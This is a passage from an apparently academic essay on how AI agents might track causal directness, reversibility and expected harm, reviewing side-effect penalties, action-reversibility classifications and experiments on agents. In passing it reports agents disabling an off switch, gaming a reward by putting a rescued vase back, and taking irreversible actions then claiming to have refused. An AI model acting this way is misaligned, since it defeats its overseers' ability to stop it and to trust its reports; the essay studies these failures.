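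### What the measure leaves out

The degree of responsibility does not depend on the length of the causal chain. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a chain in which a lit match ignites a cask of rum, the fire destroys a ship, the insurer Lloyd's suffers a heavy loss, and a ruined insurance executive commits suicide. Removing any link would have prevented the death, so the match and the insurer's loss both have a degree of 1. The law, however, does not hold people responsible for consequences this remote.

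Halpern and Hitchcock explain the difference by ranking possible situations by how normal they are. The match led to the suicide only because there was rum nearby, other flammable material near the rum, a Lloyd's policy on the ship and an unstable executive. The insurer's loss led to the suicide only because the executive was unstable, so it counts as a better cause. On this account, a cause weakens as its effect depends on more unusual conditions, but a long chain of routine steps would weaken it very little.

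The disk-space example shows how far responsibility and directness can come apart. Archiving the folder loses nothing, so the comparison needs cases in which the folder really disappears:

| What happens | Steps in between | Other agents' choices in between | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the folder | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent and a scheduled job delete it at the same moment | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
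| The agent changes a setting, and the nightly clean-up deletes it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent writes a script, an engineer approves it, and it runs | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The scheduled job halves the agent's degree of responsibility but does not make the deletion any less direct. Writing the script is a much less direct cause than deleting the folder, but the degree of responsibility is the same, because the folder would have survived if the agent had not written the script.

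Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame does distinguish writing the script from deleting the folder in advance. If the engineer approves half of all scripts, writing one has a degree of blame of 0.5 for the loss, compared with 1 for deleting the folder. But this difference comes entirely from the probability of approval, so it would disappear if the engineer approved every script, even though another agent would still be making the final choice.

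Measuring directness requires counting the causal steps and the other agents separately. Both counts come from the same causal model, but the number of steps depends on how detailed the model is. Deleting a folder may be one step in a simple model and dozens in one that includes file system operations, so step counts are comparable only within a single model. The number of other agents is more stable, but it becomes uncertain when, for example, an automatic approval system replaces an engineer and it is unclear whether the system counts as an agent.

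### Do norms shape judgments of cause?

A more basic objection is that there may be no purely causal feature to track. The philosopher Joshua Knobe and his collaborators have found that people's judgments of cause depend on who broke a rule. In a story by Knobe and Fraser, which Halpern and Hitchcock retell, a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take, but professors must buy their own. Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left.

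Participants rated whether each person had caused the problem, on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant, although both had done the same thing. A later replication by Sytsma, Livengood and Rose, on a scale from 1 to 7, found a smaller gap, with 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When they changed the story so that the professor was also allowed to take pens, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, even though the assistant's own action was unchanged.

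Halpern and Hitchcock reply by separating two things that the word "cause" runs together. One is the causal structure, in which the problem occurs only if both people take pens:

$$\text{problem} = \min(\text{professor takes pen}, \text{assistant takes pen}).$$

This equation treats the two people identically, and Halpern and Hitchcock regard it as an objective fact about the situation. Norms affect which event people call *the* cause, because people find it more natural to imagine the professor following the rule than to imagine the assistant giving up a permitted pen. Halpern and Hitchcock think this choice is part of what causation ordinarily means, so they defend a norm-free structure underneath the concept of "the cause", but not a norm-free version of the concept itself.

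The causal structure is enough for counting steps and agents, but it is less helpful for omissions. Suppose flowers die in a heatwave while their owner is on holiday. They would have lived if the next-door neighbour had watered them, but also if anybody else in the street had. People single out the neighbour who had promised to do it. Similarly, if a clean-up deletes a folder, the agent failed to cancel it, but so did every other program on the server that could have. Picking out the agent's omission requires some expectation about whose job it was to cancel the clean-up. That expectation need not be moral, since it could come from a list of assigned duties, but it is not part of the causal structure.

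The objection also applies to systems that learned from human text, where writers use "caused" in the ordinary, norm-laden way. A probe trained on sentences in which people say someone caused a harm might find a state that tracks rule-breaking. A researcher could avoid this by taking the labels from the causal model and including harms that follow directly from permitted acts.

### How language models respond

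Early tests compared models' judgments with people's. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 144 stories about causation and 62 moral dilemmas from published experiments, and 25 people answered yes or no to each. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event a cause when it was abnormal. One version of GPT-3.5 showed this tendency more strongly than people did, while smaller models did not show it.

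On the moral dilemmas, only ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared people's reluctance to accept harm done by personal force, and no model clearly preferred harm as a side effect to harm as a means. In a separate task, Nie and colleagues gave a model worked examples and asked it to label the factors in each story. It labeled causal factors correctly 85.5% of the time and moral factors 70.9% of the time. A model could therefore often identify factors like these when asked, even though at least one of them had no clear effect on its moral judgments.

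A year later, Fränken and colleagues did find that GPT-4 and Claude 2, like people, rated harm as less permissible when it was a means rather than a side effect, and when it was avoidable. Neither model clearly distinguished actions from omissions. The stories with harm as a means contain the words "as a means to", so the models could have responded to the phrase without working out the causal structure.

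Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, built a system that represents causal structure and norms separately. A language model reads a story and records whether each event meets a version of Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause. It separately records whether the event broke a norm and whether the agent acted knowingly. A fixed procedure then combines these entries to predict whether people would call the event a cause. On 1,093 stories, this raised GPT-4's accuracy from 64% to 72%, and every other model they tested also improved. One system can evidently represent both kinds of information separately, but the designers built in that separation, so the result doesn't show whether a model would make it by itself.

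The most detailed recent evidence concerns omissions. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote 218 dilemmas in pairs that lead to the same two outcomes but reverse what happens by default. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend can kill it to end its suffering. In one version, the friend waits for the driver's decision, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the other, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop the friend. A model whose answers depend only on the outcome should answer yes to one question and no to the other. Lee and colleagues count answering no to both as omission bias, because the model has recommended inaction both times, even though the results for the deer are opposite.

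Across the eight models in the main test, the rate of omission bias averaged 30% and ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. In each of three model families, the larger model had a lower rate. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 49% at 8 billion parameters and 11% at 70 billion. Among five other models, the rate ranged from 6% for GPT-4o to 25% for GLM-4.6, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 18%. These rates are higher than they would be for dilemmas in general, because Lee and colleagues picked scenarios on which simulated followers of different moral theories disagreed. In a random sample from the same pool, the eight main models averaged about 17%.

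Doing nothing always means answering "no" in these dilemmas, so a model that tends to say "no" when uncertain would get the same score as one that is reluctant to act. Versions in which "yes" means doing nothing would distinguish the two. A low score also does not necessarily mean that a model is indifferent to the wording, as Gemini 2.0 Flash shows. It recommended *acting* in both versions of 23% of the pairs.

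Lee and colleagues then tried four ways of making the models reason before answering. Thinking step by step cut the average rate from 30% to 14%, and stating a general moral principle first cut it to 21%. Arguing against a tentative answer raised the rate to 40%, and imagining the reversed situation raised it to 57%. If omission bias came from a moral principle against acting, one would expect stating a principle to strengthen it. Stating one weakened the bias in most of the models, which fits a tendency that operates before any explicit moral reasoning, but the same instruction raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 49% to 90%.

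Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. They kept the available actions the same but spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family. Most of these changes made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose to break the rule. Most models responded most strongly to the benefits, whereas the 132 people surveyed for comparison responded most strongly to family ties. The study did not vary causal directness, but it shows that a model's answer can shift by this much while the causal structure stays the same, so any test of directness has to hold these other details constant.

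They also steered one model, Llama 3.1 8B. They took the difference between the model's internal activity on each altered dilemma and on its original, then averaged these differences into a single direction, giving more weight to dilemmas where the model's choice had moved further towards breaking the rule. Adding this direction made the model more sensitive to context, and subtracting it made the model less sensitive. Because of this weighting, the direction may represent the choice itself as much as the context that prompted it.

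In all of these experiments the researchers asked for a judgment, usually a moral one. Lee and colleagues' instructions begin by telling the model that it is "answering a moral dilemma". The results therefore cannot show that a model tracks directness without judging, but the paired design would adapt well to an ordinary task. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to prepare a server for an upgrade. In one version a folder stays unless the agent deletes it, and in the other a clean-up job will delete it overnight unless the agent cancels the job. An agent that did nothing in both versions would be treating deleting the folder differently from letting it be deleted, without having been asked for an opinion. It might also just be avoiding an extra command, so the researcher would need to make it run a command whichever option it chose.

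## Reparability

In the upgrade test, the folder disappears whether the agent deletes it or lets the clean-up job delete it. How much the loss matters depends partly on whether anyone can restore the folder and whether restoring it would undo all the harm.

### Reversal, compensation and reconciliation

Someone can repair a harm by putting things back as they were, compensating the victim, or restoring their relationship with the victim. Compensation leaves the loss in place but gives the victim something to make up for it. A relationship recovers when the victim is willing to trust the offender again. This may require an apology, which guilt often prompts.

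Suppose an AI agent overwrites a colleague's report and restores a saved copy an hour later. This reverses the change to the file, but the colleague has still lost an hour. Restoring a copy can also erase later work. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, edited four test files, added a later change to a different paragraph of each, and then restored the original copies, which erased the later change in all four. Merging the versions instead removed the first edit and kept the later one.

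A password leak is harder to repair. The agent can delete the message that contained the password but cannot make readers forget it. The owner can change the password, which prevents further misuse, though an intruder may already have read private files. Waghmare and Sufi classify any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of reports of agents harming users' files, found that leaks of secrets such as access keys made up 17% of the harmful operations.

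A broken promise often cannot be reversed. Someone who promised to help a friend move house on Saturday but stayed at home cannot go back and carry the boxes. Paying for a removal van would compensate the friend for the missing help. A sincere apology might save the friendship without changing anything about the move.

Reversibility is narrower than reparability. A change is reversible if some sequence of actions leads back to the earlier state. Reparability also depends on what the victim lost and will accept. Smashing an office laptop is irreversible, but its owner may lose little if an identical one with the same files arrives the next day. Computer scientists have good methods for measuring reversibility and rough ones for compensation, but these methods don't cover relationships.

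### Blame, or only the next step?

Reparability is not a standard factor in the main theories of blame, and one could argue that it shouldn't be. On this view, blame depends on what a person knew and chose at the time, whereas repair comes later. A clerk who carelessly deletes a file is just as careless if a colleague happens to have a copy. The copy affects only what the clerk should do next, much as some computer models of emotion use "changeability" to choose a response. If reparability still affected blame, it would do so through the severity of the harm.

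The opposing view starts from what a person can foresee. A clerk who checks for a backup before deleting the file has taken a precaution, and a clerk who doesn't check seems more at fault. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to when an AI agent may act. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and two reservations are under that name. The agent may cancel one if the user has said which one. It may also cancel one without asking if it tells the user about the other while the cancellation can still be undone. If the cancellation is permanent, the same guess exceeds the agent's authority. Whether the agent was entitled to act therefore depends partly on reversibility, and acting without authority is a normal ground for blame. This is a proposed rule, not a finding about how people assign blame.

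The two views are compatible if reparability that the agent could foresee affects blame, while a lucky repair affects only the next step. It is harder to settle whether foreseeable reparability adds anything to expected harm. In the disk-space example, deleting the folder and archiving it could have the same expected harm. But if the estimated chances that somebody will need the folder are wrong, and somebody certainly will, deleting it does 100 units of harm and archiving it does 2. The reversible option limits the harm from misjudging the odds, which is a reason to prefer it even when the calculated expected harms are equal.

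A critic could answer that the agent should have included its uncertainty about the odds when calculating expected harm, which would then have accounted for the difference. That may be true of an ideal calculation. A researcher could test whether people assign blame this way by describing both options with the same expected harm and asking how much blame each deserves.

### Relative reachability

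Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using numerical rewards. If the reward covers only the task, the agent may break things that the designer forgot to mention. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, address this with a penalty for making states of the world harder to reach. The penalty compares the current state $s_t$ with a baseline $s'_t$, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing on its latest step:

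$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

Here $S$ is the set of all possible states, and $R(x; s)$ measures how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $s$. In the simplest version, $R$ is the highest probability of ever getting there. Another version reduces $R$ a little for every step needed to get there, so it also penalises changes that are slow to undo. The agent's total reward is its task reward minus $\beta d$, where the designer chooses the weight $\beta$.

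In one example, a room has nine squares and two vases. The agent moves one square at a time, up, down or sideways, and breaks a vase by stepping onto its square.

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Vase | Goal |
| Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Empty | Empty | Vase |

A state consists of the agent's position and the condition of both vases. If both vases are intact, the agent can stand on any of 7 squares. If exactly one is broken, it can stand on 8, whichever vase it is, and if both are broken, it can stand on all 9. This gives $7 + 8 + 8 + 9 = 32$ states, all reachable from the start.

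If the agent walks straight to the goal, it breaks the first vase and can never again reach the 15 states in which that vase is intact. The penalty is $15/32$, or about 0.47. Breaking the other vase as well would cut off 8 more states and raise the penalty to $23/32$, or about 0.72. The detour through the middle row cuts off no states. If the agent loses 1 point per move and $\beta$ is 10, it loses $2 + 4.7 = 6.7$ points on the direct route and 4 on the detour, so it takes the detour.

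A cruder penalty depends only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this penalizes breaking one vase and breaking a hundred equally. They compared the two penalties in a grid where the agent had to move a box out of its way. Agents with the cruder penalty took the short route and pushed the box into a corner, where nobody could get it out, while agents with relative reachability took a slightly longer route and left the box where they could still move it.

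The penalty also allows some irreversible actions. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a strict ban on irreversible changes would forbid it, however much the user wanted one. With a suitable $\beta$, the reward for making the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the small gain from a shorter path does not outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase.

None of these quantities refers to right or wrong, yet the system meets the conditions for tracking reversibility. Its estimate of $R$ varies with what the agent can undo, which is why the penalty uses it. The estimate can also be mistaken. In the experiments, it starts from the assumption that no state can be reached from any other, so the system treats a change as permanent until the agent has seen a way to reverse it. The estimate improves as the agent explores.

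### Where relative reachability fails

Most of the known failures come from the choice of baseline:

| Baseline | Situation | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | A sushi dish on a conveyor belt is about to reach a hungry customer | Takes the dish off the belt, because eating it is irreversible |
| Doing nothing from the start | The agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would break it | Collects the reward, then puts the vase back on the belt |
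| Doing nothing from the start | An off switch will stop the agent before it reaches its goal | Disables the switch |
| Doing nothing for the latest step | The agent is driving on a winding road | Can spill coffee in the car without a penalty, because doing nothing would crash the car |

The driving case is a thought experiment, and the others come from tests on small grids. Comparing the effect of each action with the effect of doing nothing for that step solved the sushi and vase problems. To catch delayed damage, such as from putting a vase on a moving belt, Krakovna and colleagues also compare what would happen later in each case if the agent then stopped acting.

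The off-switch failure occurs because the formula penalises only losses of reachability. A switched-off agent can reach very few states, so disabling the switch increases reachability relative to the baseline, and the formula has no penalty for that increase. Penalising gains as well as losses prevented this behaviour, but it can also discourage the agent from making useful changes.

Relative reachability also requires comparing all pairs of states, which is feasible only in very small environments. It counts every state equally, so the penalty in the nine-square room would be the same however valuable the vase was. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. Those weights could introduce people's moral views into a measure that otherwise doesn't use them.

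*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a later generalisation of the penalty, attainable utility preservation, which penalises actions that substantially change how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. It still measures what the agent can do afterwards rather than what anyone has suffered.

### Learning reversibility from the order of events

An agent can also estimate reversibility without a map of possible states. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) trains a model to put pairs of events from the agent's experience into chronological order. An agent walking around a room may be on the left before it is on the right, or the other way round, but an intact vase always comes before the same vase in pieces. Pairs that always occur in the same order probably have an irreversible action between them, so the model can learn to estimate reversibility without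 anyone labelling the actions.

The method can treat an action as irreversible just because nobody undoes it. If users could restore archived files but never do, archiving will look permanent. *Learning to Undo* (2025) points out that the method also looks only a fixed distance ahead, so it can miss reversals that take longer, and that it uses one cut-off for all situations. The paper replaces the classifier with a running estimate based on what the agent has managed to undo, and adds a procedure for returning to an earlier state.

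### Classes of action for software agents

Nobody can list every possible state of a company's servers, so researchers working on software agents classify actions instead. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four classes:

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing in the outside world | Reading a file |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Creating a file |
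| Compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable result | Sending an email, then a correction |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Deleting unique data without a backup |

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, from R0 for no effect to R4 for irreversible. Their extra class, "hard to recover", covers cases where recovery needs another person or an unbounded amount of effort. They call an action restorable only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user already has permission to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An audit log may record exactly what an agent deleted without giving anyone the means to restore it.

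An action's class often depends on circumstances that aren't clear from its name. When Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. People also have to make assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. When Sufi reviewed 148 of their draft ratings, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system, the resulting ratings matched the drafts for only 75, and 67 of the others were higher. Because the only reviewer was also an author, this is weak evidence about accuracy, but it suggests that the categories leave room for judgment.

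Zhai and colleagues summarise a task by its reversibility ratio, the share of available tools that change nothing or that the agent can exactly undo:

$$\rho(T) = \frac{\text{number of idempotent or reversible tools}}{\text{number of tools available for task } T}.$$

Suppose the disk-space agent has tools for listing folders, reading them, archiving them, writing scripts and deleting folders without a backup. Only deletion is irreversible, so the ratio $\rho$ is $4/5 = 0.8$. Removing the deletion tool raises the ratio to 1, even though a script could still destroy a folder once an engineer approves it. The ratio also doesn't account for how often the agent uses each tool. Zhai and colleagues infer that a sequence of $n$ actions will on average include at least $(1-\rho)n$ with unavoidable negative effects, but this follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often.

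Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use reversibility to decide whether an agent may go ahead. POLAR is a program that checks each action before a customer-service agent takes it. It consults a hand-written list of ways to undo actions and looks for a sequence $\pi$ of steps that would reverse the proposed one. The list has five tiers:

- an exact inverse exists
- the inverse works only while some condition holds
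- compensation is possible, at a loss
- the action uses something up irreversibly
- the action has effects outside the system

Each step $u$ gets a score $\phi(u)$ between 0 and 1, and the last two tiers always score 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u).$$

POLAR blocks the action if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. For example, if a cancellation fee counts as a loss of 0.3 and the list's author is fully confident in the entry, that step scores 0.7, so POLAR blocks the booking.

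Kang and colleagues tested six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks. POLAR raised the average task reward in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. The largest gains were on the airline tasks, where four models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two strongest models lost reward. Task reward doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented, and blocking more actions for any reason might have helped the weaker models. POLAR scores only how recoverable an action is, so it can block an action without judging it wrong. It would also let a saboteur make any damaging change that was easy to reverse.

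The three schemes classify the disk-space options in much the same way:

| Option | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete without a backup | Irreversible | R4 | 0 |
| Move to an archive | Reversible | R1 (restorable), if the agent may put it back | Up to 1 |
| Write a script that awaits approval | Reversible until it runs, then irreversible | R1 until it runs, then R4 | Up to 1 until it runs, then 0 |

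Archiving is reversible only as long as the archive survives. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) reports that, under default settings, the only loss in more than half of the trials with a loss was a backup copy. The copies were in the same place as the agent's data and under the same account. In one of the tasks where this happened, the agent was asked to free up space. Deleting a spare copy may harm nobody at the time, but it makes the next mistake permanent, so a system that tracked only immediate harm would miss the reduction in reparability.

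### The same act with and without an undo

In POLAR and the other classifications, designers specify which actions are reversible and what follows from that. Zhao and colleagues tested whether language-model agents act differently when a tool's effects are reversible, without a rule that requires it.

The experiment used 16 tasks in 14 domains, each with a request such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation. The agent's standing instructions stated only its role, such as travel assistant. It had one tool for searching records, one for reading them and one for taking the requested action. Two records matched the request equally well, so the agent had reason to ask which one the user meant.

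Zhao and colleagues ended the action tool's description in the irreversible version with "This action is permanent and cannot be undone." In the reversible version, they instead wrote that the act "can be undone at any time" with a restore tool, which they also provided. They ran both versions on 13 agents, using older models from a larger group of 36, and aimed for 80 runs of each agent in each version. They counted an agent as acting only if the log recorded a successful use of the action tool. Logs are more reliable evidence than the agent's own account, since *AgentAbstain* (2026) found that agents sometimes take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused.

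The comparison covered three settings:

| Setting | What the agent sees | Reported change when the act is reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Counted match | The search shows one record and says there are two | Agents that had held back acted more, with no range given |
| Two requests | The user names one clear record and then the ambiguous one, and the search lists both matches | Four agents acted more often, by 21 to 44 percentage points |
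| Hidden match | The search returns only the first match, and its description mentions this limit | Three agents acted more often, by 29 to 38 points |

Few agents showed a large rise, partly because many were already acting in almost every run. In the hidden-match setting, nine of the 13 acted in at least 94% of runs even when the act was permanent. Only the other four could have risen by 29 points, and three of them did. In the two-request setting, nine agents could have risen by 21 points, and four did. The limited room to rise doesn't explain every case, since one agent in the first setting and five in the second could have shown a rise that large but didn't.

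Zhao and colleagues did not run the reversible version on the newest models in their study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, so it is unclear whether an undo tool would make them less careful. When the action was permanent, these models never took it if the search counted or listed a second record.

#### Evidence of tracking

Nobody asked the agents whether cancelling the reservation was right, wrong or permissible, and the instructions contained no moral words. The increase in how often they acted therefore cannot be a by-product of answering a moral question, unlike the results of most experiments on causal directness. But Zhao and colleagues did not examine the models' internal activity, so an agent could still have silently concluded that a permanent cancellation would be wrong.

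What the agents told users is some evidence against the moral explanation that they followed a rule allowing a guess if the user hears about it in time to undo it. Agents following that rule should have mentioned the other reservation. In the counted-match setting, 12 agents acted in the reversible version, and 11 of them told the user about it in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The undo tool made some agents more willing to act, but most still didn't reliably disclose the guess. This fits a response to reversibility better than careful use of the rule, though an agent could accept the rule and follow it badly.

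#### Could the wording explain it?

Websites and manuals often put "cannot be undone" next to a request for confirmation. A model that learned from such text might hesitate at the phrase without representing what would happen to the reservation. The experiment cannot rule this out, because Zhao and colleagues changed the sentence and added the restore tool together. The tools were the agent's only evidence about reversibility, so even an agent that tracked reversibility would have had to rely on the tool descriptions.

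A better test would keep the restore tool's description the same and change the facts. The description could say that the tool works only on records with a saved copy, and each record could show whether it has one. An agent that tracks reversibility should act less often when a record has no saved copy. As a control, the researcher could put the word "permanent" in an irrelevant phrase, such as "permanent address", and check whether the agent's behaviour stays the same.

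*Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) makes it easier to spot when an agent is responding to wording. In its tasks, reading something can lock it, which prevents the agent from making a change it needs. The prompts with and without this rule differ in one paragraph, and the scoring compares every step with the best possible strategy. An agent that merely became warier after a warning would presumably also avoid reading things it needed to read, and lose points. To do well, an agent has to work out which actions would remove an option it will need later.

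## Expected harm

The expected harm of an action depends on more than whether its effects can be repaired. Permanently deleting a folder, for example, harms nobody if nobody will ever need it.

### The formula and its baseline

The expected loss from an option $a$ is

$$L(a) = \sum_i p_i \times s_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of each possible loss and $s_i$ its severity. The expected harm is the difference between this loss and the loss under some baseline $b$:

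$$\text{expected harm} = L(a) - L(b).$$

So far, leaving the disk alone has been harmless in the disk-space example, but a full disk can stop a server. Suppose there is a 10% chance of this, and it would cause 30 hours of work. There is a 1% chance that somebody needs the folder, which would take 100 hours to recreate or 2 hours to restore from an archive. The engineer approves half of the agent's scripts, and the disk stays full if she rejects one. The agent can also change a setting so that the nightly clean-up deletes the folder before the disk fills.

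Three baselines seem reasonable: doing nothing, following the company's usual procedure, and choosing the best alternative. The usual procedure is to clear temporary files, which loses half an hour while programs rebuild them. The best alternative here is archiving the folder. All figures in the table are in hours, and a negative number means the option saves time.

| Option | Expected loss | Against doing nothing | Against the usual procedure | Against archiving |
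|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% × 30 = 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.98 |
| Delete the folder | 1% × 100 = 1 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Change the setting | 1% × 100 = 1 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Write a script | 50% × 1 + 50% × 3 = 2 | −1 | 1.5 | 1.98 |
| Archive the folder | 1% × 2 = 0.02 | −2.98 | −0.48 | 0 |

Deleting the folder saves two hours on average compared with doing nothing, but loses almost an hour compared with archiving it. Arithmetic can't determine which comparison to use.

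Deleting the folder and changing the setting have the same expected harm under every baseline, but changing the setting is less direct because the clean-up job comes in between. A researcher could offer an agent only these two options. If it consistently preferred one, expected harm could not explain the preference.

### Counterfactual harm

The difference between two average outcomes doesn't show who ends up worse off. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with two treatments that each give an 80% survival rate for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction.

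Treatment 1 kills nobody who would have lived without it. Treatment 2 kills patients who are allergic to it, and half of them, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered untreated. Richens and colleagues argue that this is why doctors prefer Treatment 1.

Their definition compares each outcome with what would have happened to the same person under a default action, such as no treatment. In simplified form, the harm of an action $a$ that led to outcome $y$ is

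$$h(a, y) = \sum_{y^*} P(y^* \mid a, y)\,\max\big(0,\; U(y^*) - U(y)\big),$$

where $y^*$ is an outcome that the default action might have produced and $U$ measures how good an outcome is for the person. The $\max$ stops a benefit in one case from cancelling a harm in another. Averaging $h$ over the possible outcomes gives the expected harm before anyone acts.

The same method works for the folder, with doing nothing as the default and the two risks independent of each other:

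| Does somebody need the folder? | Would the server have stopped? | Probability | Effect of deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.9% | 100 hours lost |
| Yes | Yes | 0.1% | 70 hours lost |
| No | Yes | 9.9% | 30 hours saved |
| No | No | 89.1% | None |

The expected harm is 0.9 + 0.07 = 0.97 hours and the expected benefit is 2.97 hours. The difference is the two hours in the earlier table. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the change in expected utility. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore treats an hour of harm and an hour of missed benefit alike. To make an agent more careful about harm, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty $\lambda h$ from the utility, where a designer chooses $\lambda$.

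Penalising harm differs from penalising risk. In one example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of about $100, with a wide spread. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give back the $80. An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which could turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 one. An assistant that penalises variance never adds the $10, however large the penalty, because resizing or cancelling the investment always scores better on its objective. An assistant with a large enough penalty on harm does add the $10.

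Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on circumstances, actions and outcomes will favour a needlessly harmful action after some change in how actions produce outcomes. For example, an agent trained to treat deaths after Treatment 2 as worse than deaths after Treatment 1 will avoid the more harmful treatment, but only while the treatments keep working as they did in training. The proof does not show that such changes are common. Still, an agent can avoid harm in every test a researcher runs without tracking counterfactual harm, much as the spam filter blocked most fraud without tracking it.

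### Harm as causing someone to fall below a default

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Under this definition, an action harms a person if the person ends up below that level and taking that action rather than some alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one.

"Caused" here has Halpern and Pearl's technical meaning, which handles backup causes such as Billy's rock. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack just before he is hit by a cannonball that would otherwise have killed him. The heart attack did him no harm if we simply compare what happened with what would have happened without it, but it did harm him if we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him.

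In a follow-up paper, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure the amount of harm as

$$\max\big(0,\; \min(d, u') - u\big),$$

where $u$ is the person's actual utility, $u'$ the utility of the better outcome and $d$ the default. If several alternatives would have been better, the one that gives the largest figure counts. To get expected harm, one multiplies the harm in each possible situation by its probability and adds up the results.

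The choice of the default utility $d$ can reverse a decision. Suppose that medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery restores full health, with a utility of 1, but has a small probability $p$ of killing the patient, with a utility of 0. If the default is full health, medication does 0.5 units of harm and surgery does $p$ units in expectation, so surgery is better. If the patient has got used to life on medication and the default is 0.5, medication does no harm and surgery does $0.5p$ units in expectation, so medication is better.

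The two definitions give different figures for the treatments described by Richens and colleagues:

| | Harm according to Richens and colleagues | Harm according to Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0% of patients | 16% of patients |
| Treatment 2 | 10% of patients | 20% of patients |

Beckers and colleagues consider every available alternative and take being cured as the default. They count 16% of patients as harmed by Treatment 1, because 20% die after it and four in five of those would have survived Treatment 2. They count all 20% who die from Treatment 2 as harmed, including those the disease would have killed, because the treatment killed them first. Beckers and colleagues object to taking leaving patients untreated as the default, because a doctor who treats nobody would then harm nobody. Minimising harm would favour giving no treatment over giving Treatment 2,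 although Treatment 2 saves many more lives.

Richens and colleagues reply that Treatment 1 is merely less beneficial for patients it fails to cure, since they would have died untreated. They would change the default for a doctor whose guidelines require Treatment 1, and doing nothing would then count as harm. They also offer a counterexample to the rival definition, in which an officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot the soldier during a rescue attempt, and another shoots him because no one attempts a rescue. The soldier would have died either way. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have saved him, so the officer harmed him under the rival definition. That conclusion is doubtful, although holding facts fixed gives a sensible answer in the Batman example.

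The disagreement would matter for an agent that does nothing while the disk fills and the server stops. The agent has caused no harm if the default action is to do nothing, but it has caused 30 hours of harm if the default level is a working server, because archiving the folder would have prevented the failure.

### Does choosing a baseline require a moral judgment?

Some choices of baseline clearly depend on moral judgment. Richens and colleagues discuss Alice, who keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob. They hold that she merely fails to benefit him, because she has no ethical obligation to give him the clubs. If she were a shop clerk and Bob had already paid, the default would be to hand them over, so keeping them would harm him. Custom can also set the baseline. Beckers and colleagues suggest that withholding a tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend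 on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

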